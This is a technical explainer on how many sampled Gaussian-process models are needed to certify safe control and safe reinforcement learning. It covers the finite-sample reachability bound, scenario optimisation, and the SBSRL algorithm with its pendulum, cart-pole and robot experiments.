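SageDynX checks its plans against 15 to 50 sampled models instead of every plausible one. Its designers chose these numbers because the results looked accurate enough. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat and colleagues calculate how many samples a proof of safety needs. They consider a state constraint and a single run without resets.

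### Why a new worst case at every step is too cautious

Suppose a push of size $a$ moves a cart by $ba$, where the gain $b$ is fixed but unknown, somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. If the cart starts at position 0, five unit pushes forward take it to a position between 4 and 6, and five pushes back return it to 0, whatever the gain is. A planner that picks the worst gain separately at each step can use 1.2 on the way out and 0.8 on the way back, which leaves the cart at 2. If the cart has to stop within 1 of the start, this planner rejects the plan even though it works for every gain in the range.

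In *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) attribute part of SafeMPC's caution to its ellipsoids, which allow any error within the band at each step, regardless of earlier errors.

Planning with one fixed function from $\mathcal{F}_n$ would not solve the problem by itself, because $\mathcal{F}_n$ also contains functions with a gain of 1.2 for forward pushes and 0.8 for backward ones. A function drawn from the GP also reflects the kernel, so a planner that uses complete sampled functions rarely simulates combinations of errors that the kernel makes unlikely.

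### Drawing a function one value at a time

A program can't store all the values of a random function, but it needs only those at the inputs a simulated trajectory reaches. It draws a value at the first input, adds it to the GP's data as if it were an exact observation, and draws the next value from the updated GP. These values have the same distribution as if the program had drawn the whole function in advance. ActSafe's GP version simulates its particles without this update, which is why their errors partly cancel.

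In 2024, Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues tested this method on a simulated pendulum over 31 steps, using 200,000 sampled functions as a reference. The region covered by 20 functions was close to the reference region. SafeMPC's ellipsoids were far too large, and the region from a common method based on linearisation was far too small.

They also used 20 functions to plan how a simulated car should overtake other vehicles. One solver iteration took 32 milliseconds, within the car's 60-millisecond time step, but the drive they show used two iterations, which took 64 milliseconds. The 2024 theory covers the sampled planner only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

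### The chance that one sample is close

In the cart example, a finite number of sampled models can be enough. Suppose a program draws gains uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 and needs at least one within 0.02 of the true gain. Each draw has at least a 5% chance of being that close, even if the true gain is at the end of the range. The chance that all $N$ draws miss is therefore at most $0.95^N$, which falls below 5% at 59 draws.

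The task is harder for a function, because the sample must be close to the true function at every input at once. Let the next state be a physics model's prediction plus an unknown correction $g^*(z)$ and noise. Assume for now that only one coordinate needs a correction and that $g^*$ has norm at most $B$. After $D$ observations, the GP has mean $\mu$, and the program draws functions $g^1, \dots, g^N$ from it. Write $\|g\|_\infty$ for the largest absolute value of $g$ over all inputs.

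Begin with a function $g$ drawn from the GP before any data, with mean zero. Its small-ball probability is the chance that it stays within $\epsilon$ of zero everywhere:

$$\Pr(\|g\|_\infty < \epsilon) = e^{-\phi(\epsilon)}.$$

$\phi(\epsilon)$ is the small-ball exponent. If $k(z,z) = 1$, the value at a single input is within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. The chance that the values at five unrelated inputs are all that close to zero is about 3 in a million, which is an exponent of 12.6. With a smooth kernel, a function over a small region may behave as if it had only a few unrelated inputs.

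After the GP is updated on observations, the probability that a sampled function stays within $\epsilon$ of $\mu$ is at least as high as the probability, before any data, that a sampled function stays within $\epsilon$ of zero.

But the sample has to be close to $g^*$, which may differ from $\mu$. A lemma in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008) limits how much probability this shift can cost:

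$$\Pr(\|g^n - g^*\|_\infty < \epsilon) \ge e^{-\frac12\|g^* - \mu\|_D^2}\, \Pr(\|g^n - \mu\|_\infty < \epsilon).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_D$ is the norm tied to the updated kernel. (Prajapat and colleagues leave out the square when they restate the lemma, but their proof uses it.)

The same thing happens with a single number. A standard normal variable is within 0.1 of 0 with probability 0.080, and within 0.1 of 2 with probability 0.0109. The second probability is 0.136 times the first, just above $e^{-2^2/2} = 0.135$. The proof compares densities. Shifting the target by $h$ multiplies the density by $e^{-h^2/2}$ and by a second factor whose average over $w$ and $-w$ is at least 1.

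### The number of samples

The agent can't compute $\|g^* - \mu\|_D$ because it doesn't know $g^*$. But it can use the data and $B$ to compute a number $C_D$ that, with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$, is at least half the squared norm. When this bound holds, each sample is close to $g^*$ with probability at least $e^{-(C_D + \phi(\epsilon))}$.

The draws are independent, so the chance that all of them miss is at most $(1 - e^{-(C_D+\phi(\epsilon))})^N$. Setting this to at most $\delta/2$ gives the sample bound:

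$$N \ge \frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log\left(1 - e^{-(C_D + \phi(\epsilon))}\right)}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of the $N$ functions is then within $\epsilon$ of $g^*$ at every input. If the measurement noise has a known limit, $C_D$ is certain to be large enough, and $\delta$ can replace $\delta/2$.

The exponent $C_D + \phi(\epsilon)$ largely determines the number of samples. For $\delta = 0.05$:

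| Exponent | Chance that one sample is close | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | about 550 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 81,000 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | about 1.8 billion |

Raising the confidence level increases the required number of samples comparatively little. With bounded noise, lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 requires only about 2.5 times as many.

When several coordinates need a correction, a single sample must be close in all of them, so the exponents are added together. Three coordinates with an exponent of 10 each would require about 39 trillion samples. The 15 samples in SageDynX's car and drone simulations would satisfy the bound at $\delta = 0.05$ only if each had at least a 22% chance of being close in every coordinate.

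### What makes the exponent large

Before any data is observed, $C_D$ is $B^2/2$. Raising $B$ from 2 to 5 increases $C_D$ from 2 to 12.5, which multiplies the number of samples by about 36,000. $B$ is only one term of a sum in the multiplier $\beta_n$, so a cautiously large $B$ increases the number of samples by a far greater factor than it increases the width of the band.

More data can also increase the bound. For noise without a known limit, the formula is

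$$C_D = \frac12\left(B^2 - \|\mu\|_k^2 + 2\beta\sum_{i=1}^{D}|\alpha_i|\,\sigma(z_i) + \frac{\beta^2}{\sigma_w^2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma^2(z_i)\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_k$ is the norm before any data, $\beta$ is the width of the band in standard deviations, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of observation $i$ in the mean. Suppose that $B = 2$, $k(z,z) = 1$, $\sigma_w^2 = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and that the agent makes a single observation, which happens to be 0. This raises $C_D$ from 2 to about 16.8, so the bound requires over two million times as many samples as before. If the noise can't exceed 0.1, the formula for bounded noise gives only 2.5.

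Data make the sampled functions more accurate, but the theorem doesn't use this. It replaces the small-ball probability of the updated GP with the prior's smaller one, for which mathematicians have proved general bounds.

*Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) gives such limits for common kernels. Let $d$ be the number of inputs to $g^*$, $\nu$ the smoothness of a Matérn kernel (one of a family of rougher kernels), and $C$ a constant that depends on the kernel and $d$.

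| Kernel | Upper limit on $\phi(\epsilon)$ | Growth of $N$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | $C(\log(1/\epsilon))^{1+d}$ | $(1/\epsilon)^{C(\log(1/\epsilon))^d}$ |
| Matérn | $C(1/\epsilon)^{d/\nu}$ | $e^{C(1/\epsilon)^{d/\nu}}$ |

With two inputs, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the limit on the exponent by 8 for the squared exponential kernel and by 100 for a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1$. If an exponent of 5 grew by a factor of 8, to 40, the method would require almost $10^{18}$ samples, even with $C_D = 0$.

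These limits hold on a bounded set of inputs, and the sample bound also requires one. On an unbounded space, a function drawn from a GP with the squared exponential kernel is certain to exceed $\epsilon$ somewhere, so no number of samples is enough. A real controller can restrict the inputs to the allowed states and actions.

### Why scenario optimisation answers a different question

*The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) developed a theory for replacing infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them in convex problems. The planner draws $N$ scenarios from a probability distribution and finds the best decision that satisfies the constraint in all of them. The theory gives an upper bound on the probability that this decision violates the constraint in a new scenario from the same distribution.

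*Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives a simple form of the result. With $m$ decision variables and confidence $1-\beta'$, the probability of failure is at most $\alpha$ if

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta'} + m\right).$$

A ten-step plan with two commands per step has 20 decision variables. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta' = 0.001$, it needs about 1,080 scenarios. The number depends on the size of the plan but not on how complicated the uncertain functions are.

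The lower number comes with a weaker guarantee, which Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) describe as robustness against most situations instead of all. If a factory builds cars whose dynamics follow the sampling distribution, a plan with $\alpha = 0.05$ is safe for at least 95% of them. An engineer with one car doesn't know whether it is among the rest, and running the same plan again won't change that.

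The assumption is more natural for noise, because a new disturbance occurs in every run. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes earlier work on predictive control in which each scenario is a sequence of disturbances.

With a GP, the assumption of scenario optimisation also conflicts with the norm bound. Van der Vaart and van Zanten explain that a function drawn from a GP lies in the kernel's function space with probability zero, unless that space is finite-dimensional. A typical draw is rougher than the functions in the space. An unknown function with a finite norm is therefore not a typical draw, but draws can come arbitrarily close to it on a bounded set. The sample bound requires only this closeness, so $g^*$ can be any fixed function with norm at most $B$.

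Planning for a car is usually not a convex problem either, because the car's dynamics are nonlinear. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) shows that even a non-convex objective can prevent the classic theorem from being applied directly. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extend the theory to non-convex problems, but their method calculates the probability of failure only after the planner has found a solution. The planner therefore can't determine in advance how many scenarios will ensure a given level of safety.

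### From a close sample to a safe plan

One of the $N$ functions is probably close to $g^*$, but which one is unknown. The planner therefore simulates the same sequence of actions with every function and adds a margin around each trajectory to account for the remaining error $\epsilon$ and the noise.

Suppose the noise is at most $\bar w$, the correction adds directly to the state, and the true dynamics multiply a distance between two states by at most $L$ per step. After $k$ steps, the real state is then at most

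$$r_k = (\epsilon + \bar w)\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}L^i$$

from the state predicted by the close sample. Balls of radius $r_k$ around all the predictions therefore contain the real state, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all steps together.

With $L = 1.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\bar w = 0.001$, the radius after ten steps is 0.18. A method that propagated a model error of 0.1 step by step would need a radius of 1.6. Sampling reduces the error added at each step, but errors still grow at the same rate.

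### Why the planner discards samples

These balls are enough for a fixed sequence of actions, but a predictive controller plans again after every step. Suppose the cart has a true gain of 0.8 and the planner also simulates a gain of 1.2. After one push, this simulation predicts a position of 1.2, but the cart is at 0.8. If the planner restarts the simulation from 0.8, the rest of the old plan follows a different path, which may leave the allowed set. The planner could then fail to find a valid plan because of the gain of 1.2, which the measurement has already ruled out.

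Prajapat and colleagues solve this by discarding falsified samples. After each step, the planner simulates the rest of the old plan from the measured state and compares the result with the earlier prediction. It keeps a function only if the two differ at the $i$-th remaining step by at most

$$c_i = L^i(\epsilon + \bar w) + 2\epsilon\sum_{j=0}^{i-1}L^j,$$

for every $i$ from 0 up to the end of the old plan. A function within $\epsilon$ of the truth always passes this test, so the planner never discards the close sample. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\bar w = 0.001$, the limit for the measured state itself is 0.011, so the cart's planner discards the gain of 1.2 after one push.

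To leave room for these differences, the planner tightens the state constraint at step $i$ by $c_0 + \dots + c_{i-1}$. The old plan, with one action of the terminal controller added at the end, then still works for every remaining function.

This margin can be much larger than the radius of the balls. In the example above, the margin is 1.36 at step ten, while the radius is 0.18. If a growth limit of 1.1 per step also holds for all the sampled functions, the second term of $c_i$ disappears and the margin falls to 0.18.

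### What the closed-loop theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the planner finds a valid plan at the start, that $B$, $L$ and $\bar w$ are known, and that a fixed terminal action keeps the state inside the terminal set, with some margin, under every sampled function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the planner then finds a valid plan at every later step, and the real system satisfies all its state and action constraints at all times.

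If the planner's cost function meets further conditions, the system also settles near its target. The remaining distance shrinks as the noise and $\epsilon$ shrink.

The GP's data stay fixed during the run, so the controller learns only by discarding functions. It also has no incentive to visit uncertain states. Vignola and colleagues use the same bound in a reinforcement learning algorithm that does seek out informative data.

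### A car with up to 20 million samples

Prajapat and colleagues first tested the reachable sets with a simulated car making an emergency lane change. Three of the car's four state coordinates needed a correction, which depended only on its heading and steering angle. The GP learned from 45 noise-free observations on a regular grid, and the confidence level was 99%.

One driving experiment compared 200, 20,000 and 20 million sampled functions over 51 steps, or about three seconds. More samples allowed a smaller $\epsilon$ and a tighter region around the car's path, though $\epsilon$ shrank little beyond a certain number. With enough samples, the region stayed within the track. SafeMPC's ellipsoids were already extremely large after 14 steps, and over longer horizons they became too large to compute.

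A feedback controller made much of this possible. With it, $L$ was only 1.0016 in a suitably weighted norm, so the error of one step grew by a factor of about 53 over the whole manoeuvre. The noise was also tiny, at most one millionth.

The action sequence was optimised using the true dynamics. The experiment therefore compares how tightly the methods enclose the possible paths, but it doesn't show that a planner using 20 million functions could find the manoeuvre.

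### A pendulum with 70 samples

The pendulum experiment tested the full controller, which had to bring the pendulum from about 57 degrees off upright to rest upright without exceeding a speed limit. The GP had 36 observations, the tolerance was $\epsilon = 0.002$, and the noise was at most 0.0001. For a confidence level of 99.9%, Prajapat and colleagues calculated that 70 samples were enough. The controller balanced the pendulum and satisfied all constraints.

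Such a small number is possible only if each sample has at least a 9% chance of being close to the truth, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.4. The observations covered a small region with only two inputs, so the sampled functions could not differ much from one another.

In both experiments, Prajapat and colleagues estimated the small-ball probability instead of using a proven limit. They drew functions from the updated GP and counted how many stayed within $\epsilon$ of its mean. This uses the data, which the general formula ignores, but the resulting number of samples is an estimate. Counting is also practical only when close samples are fairly common. If one function in a billion were close, they would have to draw billions of functions to estimate the probability.

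Even with 70 samples, planning was too slow to run in real time. One solver iteration took about 105 milliseconds on a computer with a powerful graphics card, seven times the pendulum's time step of 15 milliseconds.

Safety may require fewer samples than the bound specifies. If the cart's true gain is 1.0 and two simulations use gains of 0.9 and 1.1, the real cart always stays between the simulated ones. A plan that keeps both simulated carts between two walls is safe for the real cart, even though neither gain is within 0.02 of the true one. The bound must also cover cases where the true function is more extreme than every sampled one.

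## SBSRL: one safety constraint for each sampled model

The sample bound gives the number of random functions needed to make it likely that at least one is close to the true dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues used it for a state constraint and a model that stays fixed during the run. Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), which Vignola and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, applies it to an agent that learns over many episodes and must keep each episode's expected cost within the budget $d$. The agent simulates a policy in every sampled model and runs it only if the predicted cost is low enough in all of them.

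### One episode, step by step

Before the first episode, the agent draws $M$ complete dynamics functions from the GP prior. It keeps these functions throughout training. In each episode $n$, it then does the following:

1. It clips every function to the GP's current error bars, which gives the sampled models $f_n^1, \dots, f_n^M$.
2. It chooses a policy by solving

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi, \mu_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \ \text{ for every } m, \qquad J_{s_n}(\pi, \mu_n) \ge d_\sigma^n.$$

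3. It runs this policy on the real system and updates the GP with the new data.

The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ tightens the budget to cover the remaining error of the closest sample. $J_{s_n}(\pi, \mu_n)$ is the expected total of the error bars $s_n$ over an episode when the policy runs in the mean model. Training ends when no policy meets both constraints. The agent then drops the second constraint and keeps the policy with the highest predicted reward.

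Suppose the budget is 10, the margin is 1, and there are three sampled models. A policy with predicted costs of 4, 7 and 8.5 passes because each is at most 9, the budget minus the margin. A policy with predicted costs of 2, 3 and 9.5 fails because 9.5 is above that limit, even though its average cost is lower. LAMBDA also evaluated policies by the highest cost among several sampled models, but without a margin or a rule for how many models to draw.

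### Why clipping keeps the close sample

The functions come from the prior, so at first they contain no information from the agent's data. Clipping adds it. For each coordinate $j$ of the next state, the agent moves any value outside the plausible band to the nearest edge:

$$f_{n,j}^m(z) = \min\Big\{\max\big\{f_{n-1,j}^m(z),\; \mu_{n,j}(z) - \beta_n\sigma_{n,j}(z)\big\},\; \mu_{n,j}(z) + \beta_n\sigma_{n,j}(z)\Big\}.$$

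Before any data arrive, the band is $B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ to either side of the prior mean, which is the range that the norm bound allows.

Suppose the true next position at some input is 0.30 and the band runs from 0.10 to 0.50. Clipping moves a sampled value of 0.80 to 0.50, which reduces its error from 0.50 to 0.20. A sampled value of 0.32 is already inside the band, so clipping leaves it unchanged. As long as the band contains the true value, clipping never moves a sample away from it, so a function within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere stays within $\zeta$. This argument requires a calibrated model, because if the band misses the true value at some input, clipping could push a close sample away from it.

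The controller in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* discards functions that its measurements rule out. SBSRL corrects such functions instead, so it always has $M$ functions.

The first clip, made before the agent collects any data, ensures that the agent has a safe policy to follow. By assumption, the safe starting policy has a cost of at most $d - \Delta$ under all dynamics that the prior knowledge allows. The first clip restricts every sampled model to those dynamics, and later clips keep the models there if the GP is calibrated. The starting policy therefore always meets the safety constraint, provided that $\Delta_\zeta$ is smaller than $\Delta$.

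The later clips are not necessary for safety, but without them the sampled models would never improve, and a policy that fails the safety constraint for one of those models would never be allowed.

Clipping also makes the sampled models quite extreme once the agent has a lot of data. Suppose $k(z,z) = 1$, the error bar at some input has shrunk to 0.01, and $\beta_n = 7.5$. The band then extends only 0.075 either side of the mean prediction. If that prediction is still near the prior mean, a function drawn from the prior falls outside the band about 94% of the time. The clipped function therefore lies mostly on the top or bottom edge, as far from the mean prediction as the band allows. But the true dynamics also lie in the band, so every sampled model is within 0.15 of them at this input. The number of samples therefore matters most where the agent has little data.

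### How the tightening covers the remaining error

Because the functions come from the prior, the agent can compute the required number of samples before training:

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-E}\right)}, \qquad E = d_x\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the small-ball exponent and $d_x$ the number of state coordinates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the functions is then within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics in every coordinate and at every input. Call its clipped version $f_n^\zeta$.

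The safety proof compares the cost of a policy under $f_n^\zeta$ with its true cost. The two functions differ by at most $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}$ at any input. By the argument behind the return-gap inequality, one step with an error of this size changes the expected cost by at most $T C_{\max}\,\zeta\sqrt{d_x}/\sigma_w$. An episode has $T$ steps, so

$$\left|J_c(\pi, f^*) - J_c(\pi, f_n^\zeta)\right| \le \Delta_\zeta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

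A policy that meets the safety constraint has a cost of at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ under every sampled model, including the close one, so the agent doesn't need to identify which model that is. The policy's true cost is at most $\Delta_\zeta$ higher than its cost under the close model, and therefore at most $d - \Delta_\zeta + \Delta_\zeta = d$.

The guarantee holds for all episodes simultaneously with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. One $\delta$ bounds the probability that no function is close, and the other bounds the probability that the band misses the true dynamics. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a known norm bound $B$, and the safe starting policy with its margin $\Delta$. It applies to every policy that meets the safety constraint, so an optimiser that misses the best such policy reduces reward without affecting safety.

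The sample bound requires a bounded set of inputs, but Gaussian noise can carry the car to any state. Vignola and colleagues describe kernels that first convert each input into features from a bounded set. For example, the features could stop changing beyond the edge of the arena, so that the unknown part of the dynamics is the same there as at the edge.

The tolerance $\zeta$ affects both the margin and the number of samples required. For an episode of 100 steps with costs of at most 1, four state coordinates and noise of 0.1, the margin is $200{,}000\,\zeta$. If the safe start leaves $\Delta = 2$, the tolerance must be below 0.00001. With $k(z,z) = 1$, the probability that a prior function is that close to its mean at even a single input is about 8 in a million, so $\phi(\zeta)$ is at least 11.7. With $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires at least $2 \times 10^{24}$ samples. A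 larger tolerance would require fewer samples, but the margin would exceed 2, and the safe start might no longer satisfy the constraint.

### Exploration as a constraint

With only the safety constraint, the agent could stop exploring, like the greedy agent that drove the wide arc around the tyres in every episode for a reward of 10. SOOPER adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and the user has to choose its weight. SBSRL instead requires each episode to contain a minimum amount of uncertainty.

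Suppose the minimum is 1. If the error bars along the wide arc add up to 0.4, the agent cannot choose the arc. It instead drives the slow pass close to the tyres, where the error bars add up to 3, even though that pass has a reward of only 7. If the error bars along the arc added up to 1.5, the agent would drive the arc, because the most rewarding policy would already provide enough information.

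The theory sets the minimum at

$$d_\sigma^n = \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_w}{2\,G_{\max}\,T\,\beta_n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated loss of reward and $G_{\max}$ is the larger of the maximum cost and the maximum reward of one step. By the return-gap inequality, the mean model's error about a policy's total cost or reward is at most $G_{\max}T\beta_n/\sigma_w$ times the policy's accumulated uncertainty. For any policy below the minimum, the error is therefore less than $\varepsilon/2$.

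This gives the agent a stopping rule. The safe start always meets the safety constraint, so the planning problem becomes infeasible only when no safe policy contains enough uncertainty. At that point, the agent knows the reward of every policy in its safe set to within $\varepsilon/2$, so more data from these policies could improve its choice only slightly.

The theoretical minimum is too small to be useful. With the numbers above, rewards of at most 1, $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\beta_n = 7.5$, it is 0.00033 for a whole episode. If the car had to learn each step of the wide arc separately, with one state coordinate, the arc would meet this minimum for about 900 million runs before the constraint forced the car to try the slow pass. A higher minimum makes the agent explore sooner but permits a larger error when training ends.

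### What the optimality theorem guarantees

The optimality theorem needs two assumptions beyond those for safety. The prior mean and the kernel must change at a limited rate, and the cube of the maximum information gain $\gamma_N$ must grow more slowly than the number of observations $N$. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, training then ends after at most $\bar n$ episodes, where $\bar n$ is the smallest whole number with

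$$\bar n \ge C\,\frac{\gamma_{\bar n T}^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the episode length, the number of state coordinates, the limits on costs and rewards, the kernel's upper limit, the noise, and $\delta$.

Training has to end because the agent can't keep encountering enough uncertainty. Every episode before the end contains at least $d_\sigma^n$ of uncertainty, so the required total grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. But each observation shrinks the error bars, so the total the agent can encounter grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of episodes. Together, these two limits bound the number of episodes by a quantity proportional to $\beta_n^4\gamma_{nT}$. Since $\beta_n$ grows roughly like the square root of the information gain, the bound grows roughly like the cube of the information gain, as in the theorem.

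For the numbers above and an information gain of 10, the bound in the proof is about $10^{21}$ episodes. ActSafe's theorem requires about as many for the same numbers.

The final policy earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best policy in a restricted set. A policy is in this set if its true cost is at most $d - \xi$, for some $\xi$ larger than $\varepsilon + \Delta_\zeta$, and it can be reached from a safe starting policy by a continuous path of policies that also meet this cost limit. As with ActSafe, a better route on the other side of the tyre may lie outside this set.

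The proof must show that the agent's safe set contains the whole path by the time training ends. Suppose the safe set ended partway along the path. A policy just inside its edge has less uncertainty than the minimum. Policies just outside behave almost identically, so their uncertainty is barely higher, and every sampled model predicts their cost with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ plus a tiny amount. Their true cost is at most $d - \xi$, so each predicted cost is at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$. These policies therefore meet the safety constraint and belong to the safe set, which contradicts the assumption that the set ended there.

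This step relies on the later clips, which keep every sampled model inside the shrinking band. The theorem covers only the final policy, whereas SOOPER's theorem also bounds the reward lost during learning.

### The version with 30 samples

The experiments with Gaussian processes use $M = 30$, the number of particles that Vignola and colleagues give for ActSafe. At $\delta = 0.05$, 30 samples satisfy the bound only if its exponent $E$ is at most about 2.35, which means each sampled function must have at least a 9.5% chance of being close. The cart-pole has four state coordinates, so $\tfrac12B^2 + \phi(\zeta)$ could be at most 0.59. Even if $\phi(\zeta)$ were zero, $B$ would have to be below 1.1. With $B = 2$, the norm bound alone contributes 8 to the exponent, which requires about 8,900 samples. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a conservative worst case and report that far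 fewer samples are enough in practice.

In the main experiments, the program also draws a new random error at every time step instead of using complete functions. With this method, called TS1, the errors partly cancel, as they do for ActSafe's particles. The theory doesn't cover TS1.

The planner searches over sequences of actions and subtracts two penalties from the predicted reward of each. The cost penalty is a fixed multiple of the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the tightened budget, summed over all the sampled models. The information penalty is a fixed multiple of any shortfall below the minimum uncertainty. In theory, the minimum uncertainty can't affect safety. But these penalties make both constraints soft, so the planner could choose a slightly unsafe plan to gain information if the information penalty were large compared with the cost penalty. Vignola and colleagues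 set the minimum by hand, keep it constant across episodes, and switch off the exploration constraint once the planner can no longer meet it.

This program handles safety almost exactly as ActSafe's GP version does. That version uses the same planner and limits the highest cost among the simulated trajectories, which is equivalent to limiting the cost of every trajectory. The remaining differences are the size of the margin and the penalty, which adds up the excess costs of all trajectories in SBSRL but counts only the largest in ActSafe. The main comparison with ActSafe therefore mostly tests the exploration rule, which is partly why Vignola and colleagues chose TS1.

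### Pendulum and cart-pole

Both tasks require the agent to swing up a pole. The limits are 6 on the pendulum's angular speed and 1.5 on the cart's distance from the centre. The cart-pole agent started with recorded data to make its first policy safe, while the pendulum agent started without any.

Vignola and colleagues give the pendulum's cost as the angular speed itself, with a budget of 6. The budget presumably applies to each step, as it did in ActSafe's version of the task, where only speed above 6 had a cost. It can't apply to the total over an episode, because swinging up takes half a turn, so with a time step of 0.05 seconds, for example, the speeds at all steps would add up to at least 63. The theorem, however, concerns the expected total.

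Across five random seeds, SBSRL met the constraint in every episode of both tasks and came close to the best possible reward. A variant that enforced the constraint only under the GP's mean prediction violated the constraint in both tasks.

Vignola and colleagues tested exploration on the pendulum by comparing SBSRL with two versions of ActSafe, one that explored for the first three episodes and one for the first five. SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than either. ActSafe doesn't use the task's reward while it explores, whereas SBSRL can optimize reward from the first episode. The exploration constraint made little difference in that episode because the most rewarding policy was already informative enough.

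The minimum mattered later on. If it was too high, the planner soon failed to meet it and switched the constraint off, so the agent behaved much like one with no exploration constraint. If it was very low, the constraint rarely changed the agent's choice, and the total reward over training could be lower. SBSRL therefore replaces a bonus weight with another number that someone has to choose, though Vignola and colleagues found that performance was not overly sensitive to this minimum.

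### Does it matter how the program draws its samples?

Another experiment compared TS1 with two methods that use complete functions. One follows the theory by drawing 30 functions from the prior and clipping them as data arrive. The other draws new functions from the updated GP in every episode and then clips them. Both represent each function approximately. All three methods used the same planner, penalties and number of samples.

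The table gives the reward in the last episode and the largest violation by any of five test runs in any episode. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

| | Pendulum, reward | Cart-pole, reward | Cart-pole, largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from the prior, clipped | −190.26 ± 1.11 | −274.78 ± 1.21 | 0 |
| New functions in every episode, clipped | −195.62 ± 7.03 | −275.07 ± 1.05 | 0.0254 ± 0.0568 |
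| New draw at every step (TS1) | −185.46 ± 2.56 | −274.80 ± 1.21 | 0 |

No method violated the constraint on the pendulum. The violations on the cart-pole are consistent with one seed having a violation of 0.127 and the other four having none, so they are weak evidence against drawing new functions.

The first row is the most relevant to the theorem. It shows that clipped functions from the prior can keep the agent safe with far fewer samples than the bound probably requires. However, TS1 was just as safe, even though its errors partly cancel. These two tasks may be too easy to reveal a difference in safety between the methods.

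The theory can cover new functions in every episode, but the agent must then recompute the number of samples from its data each time and divide the permitted failure probability among the episodes. Vignola and colleagues suggest giving episode $n$ a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2(n+1)^2)$, which adds up to $\delta$ over infinitely many episodes. With the same exponent, the hundredth episode would need about 3.6 times as many samples as the first. The exponent can also change, because data sometimes increase the bound.

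### Replacing the Gaussian process with five networks

GP computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, so it takes about eight times as long when the data doubles. For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues use an ensemble of five neural networks and treat each network as one sampled model. They built this version on MBPO, which trains a policy on short simulated rollouts.

MBPO picks one of its networks at random for each simulated step, whereas SBSRL keeps the predictions of all five so it can estimate costs separately under each. A single cost network takes the model's index as an extra input and learns the expected cost under that model. A second network does the same for accumulated uncertainty, which SBSRL measures by the spread of the five predictions. The optimiser raises the weight on a constraint while the policy violates it. The implementation also has to learn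 the reward and cost functions, which the theory treats as known.

No theorem applies to this version. Even if the five networks were independent draws from a GP prior, the bound would certify them at $\delta = 0.05$ only if each had at least a 45% chance of being close to the true dynamics. Because all five train on the same data, they may make the same mistakes, and it is possible that none is close.

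### Five simulated tasks

Vignola and colleagues tested the neural version on a cart-pole, a race car, a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a robot that must reach a goal. With the exploration constraint switched off, each agent first trained on a fixed set of data collected by a mediocre and possibly unsafe policy. It then continued to learn in the simulated environment.

For each task, they repeated the first stage with five random seeds, then ran the second stage five times from each result, for 25 runs in total. This varies the training more thoroughly than five ordinary seeds would. But all 25 runs depend on the same data, so they can't show how SBSRL would perform on a worse dataset.

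SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode on all five tasks. MBPO, whose constraint doesn't account for uncertainty, exceeded the budget on some of them. SBSRL also achieved higher reward than the baselines that stayed safe.

The other baseline was SOOPER, which uses a similar architecture. Vignola and colleagues gave it a fallback policy and cost estimates from the same first stage that prepared SBSRL. This makes the starting points comparable, but SOOPER depends heavily on its fallback policy and penalty coefficient. Wendl and colleagues require a fallback policy that is safe under every initially plausible model, and a policy trained on possibly unsafe data may not meet this requirement. The result is good evidence that SBSRL makes better use of this starting point, but the ranking could be different with a fallback policy prepared specifically for SOOPER.

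The cart-pole experiments also varied the number of networks, with 25 seeds for each size. Five networks were enough to keep the agent safe throughout training. With more networks, the cost stayed further below the budget and the reward fell slightly. This is expected, because each new model adds a constraint, which can only shrink the set of allowed policies.

### What the mean-only comparison isolates

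Vignola and colleagues also compared the neural version on all five tasks with a mean-only variant, which applies the constraint to the average of the five networks' cost estimates. If the estimates are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 20 and the budget is 15, the variant accepts the policy because the average is 11.6, while SBSRL rejects it because one estimate is 20. SBSRL earned about as much reward as this variant and met the constraints in all runs.

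The GP variant computes the cost under one average model instead of averaging several costs. Both variants learn and explore in the same way as SBSRL and differ from it only in the safety constraint, so the comparison isolates the effect of including model uncertainty in that constraint. ActSafe's experiments had already shown a similar effect on the same two GP tasks.

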